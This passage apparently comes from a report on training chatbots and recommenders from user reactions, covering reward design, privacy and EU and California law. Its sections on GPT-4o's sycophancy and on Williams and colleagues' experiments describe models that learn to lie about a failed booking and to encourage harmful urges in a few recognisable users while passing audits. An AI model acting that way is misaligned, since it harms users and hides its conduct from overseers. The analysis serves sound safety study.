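The judgments of trained annotators were the main part of Version 12's reward, so it doesn't cleanly test user reactions. It is better evidence that any learned reward can fail when a model is optimized too hard for it. Still, because of this result and the four biases, the team stopped using predicted reactions as a direct target for reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model to earn higher scores. They now use predictions of whether a user will continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up only as extra scores when choosing which candidate replies to keep as training examples.

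Correcting the reward model doesn't remove all of a chatbot's bad habits, either. When the team hid emoji from the reward model, the chatbot's average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because it copied the style of earlier messages. The project also aimed to increase engagement, so its successful versions' gains of up to 19.4 percent on one engagement measure don't show that users were better off.

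### Learning from complaints and from reading

A heart reaction carries little information, so developers might learn more from what people write next. Someone who asks "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" has identified what the last answer lacked. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied such messages in two public collections of chatbot conversations. They looked for praise and for four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing a request, pointing out an error, correcting an error, and asking for something missing. In the 109 conversations they labeled by hand, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, most of it negative.

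User feedback is plentiful but hard to extract from conversations. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to find the feedback in whole conversations, the model found only 36 percent of it, and 39 percent of the messages it flagged were not feedback. In one of the collections, many of the users who praised an answer had been trying to get the chatbot to break its safety rules and were praising it for doing so. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would therefore reward those answers too.

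The team therefore concentrated on complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers that users had complained about, either with access to the complaint or from the original question alone, and trained smaller models on the rewritten answers. The scores below are for one of those models, Vicuna-7B, trained on conversations in which people used a chatbot for everyday tasks.

| Training data | Short questions (MT-Bench) | Longer, harder questions (WildBench) |
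|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Rewritten without seeing the complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| Rewritten using the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Training on users' complaints improved the model's answers to short questions but made its answers to hard ones worse than before. Liu and colleagues suggest that the harder questions already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows the stated request less closely. A complaint is also evidence about only one person's request. If a user complains that a plot's axis has no label, the complaint shows how to fix that plot but doesn't show that everyone wants more detail.

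Mouse movements and gaze are even more plentiful, since nearly everyone reads the answer. Chang and colleagues recorded them, with consent, from 59 paid online workers during 1,336 question-and-answer tasks, using webcams to estimate where each person was looking. In about half the tasks, the workers saw two answers side by side and said which they preferred. They tended to spend longer on the answer they preferred and to read more of it. A model given only the text predicted their preference correctly 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Adding mouse and gaze data raised its accuracy to 64 percent.

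The gain is real but modest, and it may be smaller than it looks. The team picked the 50 most useful measurements using all of its data, including the examples it later tested on, which tends to inflate accuracy. Without that selection, accuracy was 61 percent. The result also rests on only 695 comparisons, and 27 people completed 80 percent of the tasks. These people were paid to read and compare answers, so they may have read more carefully than someone who wants a quick recipe. The mouse data also partly recorded scrolling, because people had to move the pointer over a long answer to read the rest of it.

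Chang and colleagues then used the predictions to train eight small language models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters. An AI judge scored the models' answers out of ten before and after training. Scores rose by 0.12 points when the predictions used text alone, 0.35 when they also used mouse data, and 0.19 when they used text, mouse and gaze data. Adding gaze data improved the predictions but reduced the gain from training, possibly because the models learned the noise in the webcam data.

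Such a reward model can also score an answer only after someone has read it, so unlike Meta's model of hearts, it can't choose between drafts that nobody has seen. Even an accurate model would not entitle a company to the data. Chang and colleagues warn that their work may encourage companies to track people's mouse or eye movements without consent. This risk is one argument for devices that hide gaze data from applications.

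### When users like a worse chatbot

The biases so far mostly made chatbots annoying. A more serious failure happens when users reward answers that harm them. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

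OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can favor agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the episode does not show how much of the damage came from the ratings alone.

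OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good. In a small live trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but none of the formal tests that could affect the launch measured sycophancy. The company weighed the testers' doubts against the users' approval and released the model. By Sunday, April 27, staff could see that the model was sycophantic. They changed its standing instructions that night, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

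The live trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also added to training. A model that had learned to earn approval would likely do well in it, so the good result was not independent evidence of quality. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It later promised to block launches over problems with a model's behavior even when the metrics look good.

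GPT-4o's sycophancy was widespread enough for OpenAI to notice it within days. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied a form much harder to detect. They trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and gave bad ratings when the chatbot admitted it. After training, the chatbot told users the booking had succeeded, or suggested they might not want to travel after all.

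In another scenario, users told a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, such as a wish to take drugs. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a few rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their urges. Even when these were 2 percent of users, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background details and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An audit of randomly chosen conversations could find good behavior 98 percent of the time. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

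Williams and colleagues tried two obvious remedies, and neither worked well. In the therapy scenario, mixing in safety training barely reduced the harmful behavior but improved the model's scores on standard tests. Having a second AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some scenarios, but in the booking scenario the chatbot switched from lying to talking people out of their trips, which is harder to detect.

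Language models played all the users in these experiments, and the researchers designed the ratings to be easy to exploit, so the results don't show how often this happens in real products. The mechanism requires only a small group of people who reward bad answers and whom the chatbot can recognize. People who ask a chatbot to approve of a decision they already half regret seem like a plausible example.

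### Monitor, filter, then train

The same signal can be safe in one use and harmful in another. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) compared two uses on Ash, a mental health support chatbot from Slingshot AI. The researchers combined 26 predictions about users' behavior, such as whether the person would gain an insight, complain or return, into one reward. In simulated conversations, using this reward to pick the best of 64 candidate replies reduced complaints. Training the chatbot on the same reward by reinforcement learning increased complaints, and the average reply grew from 116 to 253 words without adding much useful content.

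A developer should start with the use that puts the least optimization pressure on a signal, and move to uses that add more only when the evidence supports it.

In the **Monitor** stage, the developer records the signal but does not let it affect any reply. As in the tests of feeds, the developer also surveys a random sample of users about particular replies. The survey covers each kind of task and includes users who gave no reaction. If users give hearts to helpful replies when asking for recipes but to farewells in casual chat, the developer can trust hearts only for recipe requests. A sudden fall in ratings is a good reason to read some conversations, but a rise is not enough to approve a new model, as the GPT-4o case showed.

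The chatbot drafts several replies, and separate checks discard any that are false, unsafe or unhelpful. The chatbot then uses the predicted reaction to choose among the rest. Suppose someone asks whether a fruit diet will cure a friend's illness. The checks should remove every draft that says yes, even if it would get many heart reactions. The chatbot can then use the predicted reaction to choose between a blunt correction and a kind one.

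Filtering also puts optimization pressure on the signal, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that this pressure grows with the number of candidates. If 1 percent of acceptable drafts contain flattery and the reward model always ranks flattery first, choosing from 4 drafts puts it in about 4 percent of replies, and choosing from 64 puts it in about 47 percent. A developer should start with a few candidates and have people who cannot see the scores compare filtered replies with unfiltered ones. If adding candidates keeps raising the predicted score but these people do not find the replies any better, the signal cannot improve the replies further.

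**Train.** The signal should become a training target only after it passes these checks:

1. Higher predicted scores go with better replies on an independent measure, in every major kind of task and among users who may be especially easy to influence.
2. Adding a farewell, a compliment or agreement with a false belief to an ordinary reply does not raise its score.
3. Filtering with the signal has improved replies for real users, without side effects such as more complaints or less willingness to talk openly.
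4. Tests for sycophancy and deception can block a release even when users like the new model. These tests include conversations like those in the training data, because the harmful behavior in Williams and colleagues' experiments appeared there and not in standard tests.
5. The developer has set limits in advance on the signal's weight and on how far scores may rise, and can quickly restore the previous model.

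The third check requires looking at several behaviors together. When Zhu and colleagues rewarded only users' agreement with the chatbot, simulated users showed fewer signs of distress but also wrote shorter messages. The researchers concluded that users were disclosing less rather than feeling better. Rewarding only longer messages led users to dwell on their troubles instead.

Training can work after this kind of screening. Zhu and colleagues tested different rewards on simulated users, had people read the resulting conversations, and then trained a version of Ash on pairs of better and worse replies. In a live trial with about 6,700 users in each group, the share still using Ash a week later was 2.6 percentage points higher with the new version, whose users also expressed more appreciation and insight. The trial did not measure whether users' symptoms improved, so its main result is still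 about use of the product.

Once a developer trains a chatbot on a user reaction, that reaction becomes a poor measure of the chatbot's quality, because the chatbot may have learned to elicit it without providing the quality that used to cause it. The developer needs at least one measure that is never used in training. For example, the developer could ask users a few days later whether the advice turned out to be right, or whether a booking the chatbot reported making existed.

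## Weighing the harm of a wrong reading

A system can act on an inference, ask the person about it or ignore it, and the best choice depends on how much harm an error would do as well as how likely one is. An inference that is right 80 percent of the time is good enough for a music app choosing a song, because the listener can skip a bad choice, but it is much too unreliable for an agent booking a nonrefundable flight, where a mistake may lose the traveler hundreds of dollars.

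A simple rule needs four numbers. Let p be the probability that the inference is right, b the benefit of acting on it if it is right, c the cost of acting on it if it is wrong, and k the cost of asking, including the interruption. The expected values are:

- act: pb − (1 − p)c
- ask: pb − k
- ignore: 0

The value of asking assumes that the person answers correctly and that the system drops the inference if the answer is no. Ignoring the inference has a value of zero because the system does what it would have done without it.

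| | Song | Nonrefundable ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being right (p) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Benefit if right (b) | 1 | 50 |
| Cost if wrong (c) | 1 | 950 |
| Cost of asking (k) | 2 | 2 |
| Value of acting | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 40 − 190 = −150 |
| Value of asking | 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 | 40 − 2 = 38 |
| Best option | Act | Ask |

Asking is better than acting when the expected loss from an error, (1 − p)c, is greater than the loss from asking, k. The agent would have to be about 99.8 percent sure before buying the ticket without asking. Asking about the song is worse than playing the wrong one, so the app should never ask. It should play the song if p is above 50 percent and otherwise ignore the inference.

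A rough estimate of p is therefore often enough. The danger is that a system will wrongly claim to be nearly certain and not ask the user. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 language models three facts about a fictional person and set them tasks such as choosing a gift or describing the person's apartment. Between 35 and 49 percent of each model's claims about the person went beyond what the facts supported. These are not error rates, because an unsupported claim can still be true. The models that reported the fewest unsupported claims tended to make the most, although 12 models are too few to be sure of this pattern. A designer should estimate p from how often similar inferences have turned out to be right, not from the model's stated confidence.

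### Corrections and repeated use

The idea of weighing whether a question is worth asking is decades old. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) traces it to design principles by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz. OpenAI has given its models similar guidance, which *SpecEval* (2025) quotes. The guidance favors making a reasonable guess and stating the assumption so that the user can correct it, unless a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse. One of its examples is a text sent to a user's ex instead of their spouse.

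Being able to correct a mistake can change whether the agent should ask before booking the ticket. Suppose the right flight is worth 50 to the traveler, and the agent has a 20% chance of booking the wrong one. The ticket is refundable, so the traveler can still get the right flight, but the trouble of fixing the mistake reduces the value by 5. Booking immediately is then worth 50 − 0.2 × 5 = 49 on average. If asking first also leads to the right flight, but the interruption reduces the value by 2, asking is worth 50 − 2 = 48. The agent should therefore book, provided that the traveler would notice a mistake in time and has authorized the agent to spend the money.

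*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that makes this comparison. It lists several things the user might want, simulates the answers to possible questions, and estimates how much each answer would improve its next action. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the trouble of asking.

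In simulated cooking tasks, where users had unstated preferences such as nondairy milk, one reasoning method was given examples of other users' preferences. It satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the current user's preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, it asked for clarification less often when users could correct its answers, while other reasoning methods did not. Language models played the users, so the tests did not measure how much real people mind questions or how reliably they notice errors.

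An inference that a system stores and reuses needs a different calculation. Suppose the music app uses "likes sad songs" to choose 100 songs. If it never revises the inference, acting without asking is worth 100 × 0.6 = 60, while asking once is worth 100 × 0.8 − 2 = 78. With these numbers, asking is worthwhile if the app will use the inference more than ten times. In a small pilot by Sun and colleagues, the models that accumulated inferences fastest removed only 0.4 to 5 percent of their earlier ones. But the pilot covered two fictional people, and the models had instructions to preserve what they had stored.

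A stored preference may be correct and still not apply to the present request. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that remembers that a user likes strong rhythms and suggests fast music when the user wants help falling asleep. The relevant p is the probability that the preference applies to the present request.

### Profiles that create their own evidence

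A stored inference can also affect the evidence that is supposed to correct it. Suppose a recommender system infers that someone wants videos about an illness, and 16 of the next 20 videos it shows are about that illness. The person finishes a quarter of the illness videos and a quarter of the others. The log then records four finished videos about the illness and one about something else, so 80 percent of the person's completed viewing seems to confirm the inference. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this a self-fulfilling feedback loop, in which a prediction leads to decisions that make it appear true.

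Comparing completion rates would reveal the error in this example, because the rate is the same for every subject. But it would not help with subjects the feed never shows. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) found evidence of this problem on one of China's largest short-video platforms. In 2022 the platform tried to reduce late-night viewing with clips of celebrities telling people to go to sleep. For a random group of users, it raised the clips' ranking between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed.

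Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent during the campaign compared with the control group. It was still 3.6 percent higher eight weeks later, although the platform had stopped promoting the clips. Luo and colleagues think the system had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity content and, because it rarely showed them any, had received little evidence of the error. These users' responses to the clips supplied that evidence, and their feeds shifted toward related categories such as games and anime.

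The lasting change in the feeds supports this explanation. But Luo and colleagues interpret the extra use as a sign that the feeds better match people's preferences, and watching more videos at 3 a.m. is weak evidence of that. The system may have learned what keeps people awake instead of which preferences they would endorse.

These loops can affect some groups more than others. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) explains that people whom a system models less accurately receive less relevant recommendations and engage less, which widens the original disparity. A different loop may operate on X, where people who reply to posts they dislike may be shown more posts like them.

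In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated recommendations using data from online shopping and music streaming. As people followed more recommendations, their own consumption could become more diverse, while overall demand often became more concentrated on popular items. A varied history is therefore not enough to show that a profile is accurate.

### When the feed changes the person

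In the example of the 16 illness videos, only the log changes, but a feed can also change the person's interests. Someone who sees medical scares for months may become anxious about their health and start wanting more videos about it. The system's original prediction then becomes true because the system acted on it.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies such changes, called *induced preference shifts*. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, for example because more content is available for them. A system trained to maximize engagement over a long period therefore has an incentive to move people toward the easier ones, even if nobody designed it to.

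They simulated users whose preferences changed in response to what they saw. Users with certain preferences chose more predictably, which corresponds to a higher β, and a recommender could get more engagement from them. One recommender maximized immediate engagement and another planned ahead. A third also planned ahead, but was trained to give equal weight to the three measures in the table, which score the same recommendations against different preferences.

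| Preferences used to judge the recommendations | Immediate engagement | Long-term engagement | Long-term, with all three measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement, but its choices had almost no value when judged by what users had wanted at the start. Including the other two measures in training largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues describe that loss as slight, but a company might not accept it.

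The simulation shows that this can happen, not that it is common. Carroll and colleagues deliberately gave the recommender something to gain by shifting preferences. They also used random recommendations to represent "natural" change, which is debatable because a random feed influences people too. And many changes are welcome, such as when a feed introduces someone to chess. Carroll and colleagues therefore treat a large departure from these baselines as a reason to investigate.

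There is some evidence of lasting influence on real users. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that moving people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one in the seven-week experiment on X shifted their political opinions in a conservative direction. It also led them to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the algorithm was switched off. The switch to the algorithmic feed had no detectable effect on which party people identified with. Following an account is deliberate, so it looks like strong evidence of a preference, but in this case the feed had helped to produce it.

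The rule can allow every step of such a shift when applied to one inference at a time, because b and c are measured by what the person wants at that step. Sycophantic chatbots raise a similar concern if people come to want the agreement they keep receiving.

### When a correct inference does harm

The rule also works only if acting on a correct inference helps. Suppose an app correctly infers from someone's searches that they are pregnant and shows advertisements for cribs on a tablet the family shares. If the person has not told anyone, the advertisements could reveal the pregnancy to the family.

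Adding the harm of exposure, e, changes the value of acting to p(b − e) − (1 − p)c. If b and c are both 1 and e is 20, acting is worth −15.4 at p = 0.8 and −18.1 at p = 0.95, so a more accurate model does more harm. When e is greater than b, acting is never worthwhile, however confident the system is. Asking "Are you pregnant?" on the same tablet would also expose the secret, so the system should ignore the inference.

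The person exposed may not be the user. A feed full of videos about one illness could reveal a friend's diagnosis to anyone looking over the user's shoulder, although the friend never used the app.

An inference can be unwelcome even when nobody else sees it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes research in which an assistant's use of personal information felt unnecessary, distracting or intrusive. Whatever legal protection such inferences have, a designer should estimate the harm that exposure could do on sensitive subjects before the system acts on them. Accuracy measures will not capture this harm because they count every correct guess as a success.

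### When people know the system is watching

People may change their behavior when they expect a system to draw conclusions from it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with a music player they had built. They recruited 750 people and analyzed data from 657. They told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to listening time. In fact, everyone heard songs chosen at random.

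In a five-minute session, people in the first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 in the second. Mentioning likes may have prompted some people to use them, but the second group, whose instructions did not mention likes, still used them less than people who were told nothing about the algorithm. People who expected personal recommendations at the end also gave about 3.6 more likes and dislikes than people who thought the study was about the public's general taste.

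About 47 percent of participants described similar behavior on real platforms, but this figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers and its results varied considerably. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted more punk music. Others avoided liking songs they enjoyed, kept several YouTube accounts or searched for embarrassing things in a private window. One left the room with videos playing so that the algorithm would not pigeonhole them.

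Whether a viewer finishes a video is harder to interpret when the viewer considers how finishing it will affect future recommendations. Suppose a viewer values a video at +1 but expects that finishing it will bring many similar videos, which they value at −2 in total. They act as if the video were worth −1. In the choice formula with β = 1, they finish it 27 percent of the time, as often as someone who values the video at −1 and ignores future recommendations.

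People's behavior also depends on what they believe about the algorithm, so data collected under one algorithm may be misleading under another. Cen and colleagues point out that a new algorithm could get more likes because its suggestions are worse and people try harder to correct them. Strategic behavior can still be informative, since the thumbs-up for Blink-182 was good evidence about the genre even though it was bad evidence about the song.

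Managing a profile also takes work. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) measures this burden by how far ahead users must plan for steering an algorithm to be worthwhile. In the model, users have the impulsive and reflective selves described earlier, but the reflective self decides only whether to start on an item. One example of such a user is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer.

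Suppose the singer's music keeps this person listening for ten minutes on average and calm music for four. A system that maximizes listening time will recommend calm music only if the person refuses the singer's music more than 60 percent of the time, because 40 percent of ten minutes is four. Each refusal means giving up something enjoyable now for better recommendations later, so people who don't plan far enough ahead will keep getting the singer's music.

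Shirali shows that even a small extra action, such as clicking a button to signal disinterest, can greatly reduce this burden. But the platform has to respond to the click. Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026) reports complaints that skipping videos or choosing "not interested" does not work well.

### Tests that could reveal these failures

Ordinary accuracy tests can miss these problems. Users can respond only to what a system recommends, and *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that these responses can end up in both the training data and the test data. A model can then score well by predicting reactions to its own earlier recommendations. Designers need tests that change what people see or ask them directly what they prefer.

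| Failure | Possible sign in the data | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming profile | Viewing of a topic rises and falls with how often the feed shows it | Reduce the topic for a random group, then survey them |
| Induced preference shift | Engagement rises while the feed fits people's initial preferences less well | Randomly assign people to different recommenders and survey them before and after |
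| Exposure through a correct inference | Predictions are accurate, but people delete their history or leave after seeing a sensitive recommendation | Ask people which kinds of inference they would not want the system to use |
| Strategic behavior | People like songs they quickly skip, or their behavior changes after news about the algorithm | Give random groups different descriptions of the algorithm but the same items |

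For the illness feed, a designer could test the inference with a *randomized holdout*, a random group of users for whom the system ignores it. The feed would stop promoting illness videos to this group for two weeks but leave search unchanged. The designer would then ask users inside and outside the holdout whether they wanted more of these videos, fewer or about the same. If people in the holdout searched for the videos or asked for them back, the inference was probably right. If they had finished many such videos before but did not miss them, the completions were misleading evidence of what they wanted.

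Large platforms can run experiments of this kind. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes one in which Netflix randomly divided users into eight groups of about a million each. For five weeks, each group saw more recommendations from a chosen category, such as films or unscripted shows, in place of some others. The experiment measured how recommendations affect viewing. A designer who wants to know whether people miss a topic would instead recommend it less and add the survey.

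The survey about sensitive inferences should go to a random sample of all users. If a question about pregnancy went only to users the system had inferred were pregnant, receiving it would reveal the inference.

A platform should also keep measuring after a test ends, because the system may still use what it learned, as it seems to have done after the sleep campaign. A holdout can leave people's profiles unchanged only if the behavior recorded during the test stays out of the training data.

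## Getting permission to draw inferences

An inference could pass all of these tests without the person having agreed to it. Agreement can cover three things. A person may let a company record their behavior, such as which videos they watch. They may let it infer something from that behavior, such as an interest in a particular illness. And they may let it use the inference for a particular purpose, such as choosing videos or advertisements.

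People can have good reasons to let a company record their behavior but not draw inferences from it, or to accept an inference for one use but not another. A video app has to record where a viewer stopped in order to resume from the same place, and few viewers would mind. The app could also infer from that record that a viewer who replayed the part about symptoms three times is ill, or is close to someone who is. The viewer might accept that inference if it led to better medical videos, but object if it led to advertisements for life insurance. A company that uses a single button to ask for permission to record behavior, draw inferences and use them doesn't let the viewer make these distinctions.

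### Why permission to collect is not enough

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* explains why sharing information for one purpose does not make it available for every other. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and the later book *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum argues that privacy means information moving in ways that fit the context in which people shared it. She describes each movement by its subject, sender and recipient, the kind of information, and the terms on which it is shared. If a doctor tells a patient's employer about an illness the patient disclosed in confidence, the recipient and the terms have changed, which violates the norms of medicine. Nissenbaum treats such a violation as a strong reason for suspicion, but she accepts that a new practice can still be justified if it serves the purposes of the context better than the old one did.

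A search for symptoms fits this description well. The searcher sends it to get results, so passing it to an advertising system changes both the recipient and the terms. An inference that the searcher's friend is ill fits less well, because the platform produced that information and the searcher never sent it to anyone. New services also lack settled norms, and a company that introduces a practice can later cite users' familiarity with it as evidence that they expect it.

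The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt addressed inferences directly in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They argued that European law gave people much weaker control over what companies conclude about them than over the data they hand over. Their proposed right would apply to "high-risk" inferences, which either invade privacy or damage reputations, or are hard to verify and affect important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to justify three things:

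- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
- why the inference is acceptable and relevant for the purpose
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable

The person could then challenge an inference they thought unreasonable. Under the proposal, an inference must be accurate, but accuracy alone does not justify it. Suppose an insurer wants to identify people who are anxious about their health from the videos they watch at night, and charge them more. Even if it proved its method accurate, it might fail to show that late-night viewing is an acceptable basis for setting premiums.

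Someone would still have to decide what counts as acceptable, and companies and their users will often disagree. The focus on high-risk inferences also leaves out most of what a feed does. A guess that someone likes sad songs is harmless by itself, but a few hundred such guesses might reveal a depressive episode. The right remains a proposal, but the European Union's highest court has since extended protection to some inferences.

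### What counts as consent in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers collection, inference and use. It defines *profiling* as automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their preferences and interests. Ranking a feed's videos by what each viewer has watched is therefore profiling.

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for processing personal data, and consent is one of six. Article 4 defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of someone's wishes, given through a statement or a clear affirmative act. Recital 32, in the preamble, excludes silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Under Recital 43, consent is presumed not to be free if a company bundles operations that people could reasonably accept or refuse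 separately. This supports asking about collection, inference and use separately.

The Court of Justice of the European Union applied these ideas in *Planet49* (2019). A company running an online lottery showed players a pre-ticked box that allowed cookies to track their browsing. The Court held that leaving the box ticked was not consent, because a player might not have read the text or even noticed the box. It held that pressing the button to enter the lottery was not consent to the cookies either, because players pressed it for another reason.

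Both points also apply to preference signals. Leaving a box ticked is like letting autoplay continue, and entering the lottery is incidental behavior. European law therefore requires much better evidence of consent to an inference than platforms usually require for the inference itself. For example, a platform may count a video that played to the end in an empty room as a sign of interest, but it could never count the same inaction as consent.

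### Clicks and sensitive inferences

Companies can sometimes rely on a legal basis other than consent. Meta defended doing this for Facebook in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), a case that began when Germany's competition authority objected to Facebook combining users' accounts with data from other websites and apps. Meta argued that it needed to personalize content to fulfill its contract with users. The Court doubted this, because Facebook could offer an equivalent service without personalization, but left the final decision to the German court. It also held that users of a free social network can't reasonably expect the company to use their data for personalized advertising without their consent. For that consent to be free, users must be able to refuse particular kinds of processing without giving up the whole service, although the company may charge an appropriate fee for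 the alternative if necessary.

The GDPR has stricter rules for data that reveal a person's health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other sensitive matters. A company may process such data only under specific exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent or has "manifestly" made the data public. In Meta's case, the Court held that visiting a website about a sensitive subject does not make the visit public. Pressing a "Like" or "Share" button makes the information public only if the person has explicitly chosen beforehand, for example in their settings, to make it visible to everyone.

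The Court had already extended this protection to information that someone has to deduce. *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022) concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required officials to declare their interests, and the authorities published the declarations online. Naming an official's spouse or partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation, so the Court treated the name as sensitive data. In the Facebook case, it added that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. A platform that labeled the person reading about an illness as ill would be wrong, because the patient was a friend, but it might still be processing health data.

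It's unclear how far this reasoning extends. Someone who watches kosher recipes may be Jewish, and someone who looks for step-free routes may have a disability, so almost any detailed history reveals something sensitive. A strict reading would require explicit consent for much of what feeds now do, so people would face many more requests for it. A loose reading would let companies avoid the rule by giving a sensitive inference a bland label, such as "interested in oncology news."

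### European rules for feeds

The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users information about recommender systems and some choice over them. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options for changing them. A platform that offers several ways of ordering content must let users switch between them directly where the content appears. Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union, to offer at least one option not based on profiling for each recommender system.

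These rules let users choose a feed without profiling, but the DSA allows the profiled feed to be the default, so someone who never looks for the other option has not chosen between them. Article 27 also covers only the system's general parameters, not its conclusions about a particular person, so a user can learn that watch time affects the feed without learning that the system has classified them as anxious about an illness. A feed without profiling may suit some people badly, but Article 38 at least lets them refuse the inference without closing their account.

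The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors advise platforms to prioritize what children explicitly tell them over signals from children's behavior. This comes close to official guidance on which signals to count as evidence of preferences. As Trattner explains, the guidelines also recommend complete and permanent feed resets, and feedback controls with swift, direct and lasting effects. Platforms do not have to follow the guidelines, but the Commission uses them to assess whether a platform has met its legal duty to protect minors.

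The Digital Fairness Act may also add rules on unfair personalization, but the Commission was still preparing it in mid-November 2026, so it creates no duties for designers yet. Trattner wants new legislation to ensure that an explicit removal or pause lasts as long as the user asked, and that people can suspend one inferred interest while keeping the rest. Under these demands, a person's later behavior would not override their refusal of an inference.

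### California's rule for minors

California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976), which became law in September 2024, prohibits personalized feeds for minors unless a parent agrees. It applies to services where an "addictive feed" is a significant part of what they offer. The definition of that term doesn't mention addiction. As federal judge Davila (2026) explains in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, it covers feeds of user-generated or user-shared media that a platform selects or ranks, even partly, using information provided by the user or otherwise associated with the user or their device.

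The exceptions mostly protect things the user has asked for. The table applies the Act's wording to some common cases.

| Basis for choosing what a minor sees | Allowed without parental consent? |
|---|---|
| Videos the minor watched, liked or replied to | No |
| Interests the platform inferred from other activity | No |
| A specific video or creator the minor expressly requested | Yes |
| A creator the minor asked to block | Yes |
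| Search terms not tied to the user or device | Yes |
| Privacy and accessibility settings | Yes |
| The next video in a creator's existing series | Yes, if it does not play automatically |
| A request for more about a topic | Unclear |

The Act prohibits platforms from using likes to rank a feed because a like under one video is not an express request for others. It restricts explicit feedback as well as incidental behavior. A teenager who fills in a survey about their interests has "provided" information, so a platform can't use the answers to rank a feed unless they amount to an express request. A request for more chess videos is a difficult case because the exceptions refer to particular media and creators. New York and other states supporting California told the court that platforms may recommend anything that responds to a user's affirmative conduct, which would probably include the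 chess request.

Parents also get two controls. One limits personalized feeds to an hour a day unless the parent changes the limit, and the other lets the parent make a non-personalized feed the default. For now, the Act applies only if the company actually knows that a user is a minor. From January 1, 2027, according to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *SB 976* (2024), a company will need a parent's consent to show a personalized feed unless it has reasonably determined that the user is not a minor. The California Attorney General's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026) lists draft rules, published in May 2026, on checking ages and obtaining parental consent. The department was still reviewing public comments on them.

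### Is a personalized feed speech?

Meta, Google and TikTok argue that the restrictions on personalized feeds violate the First Amendment. They sued separately after NetChoice, a trade group, challenged SB 976 as a whole and largely lost on these provisions. In that 2025 ruling, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, held that courts would have to examine each company's feed. It described a range from feeds that express a platform's own message to feeds that reflect users' "revealed preferences."

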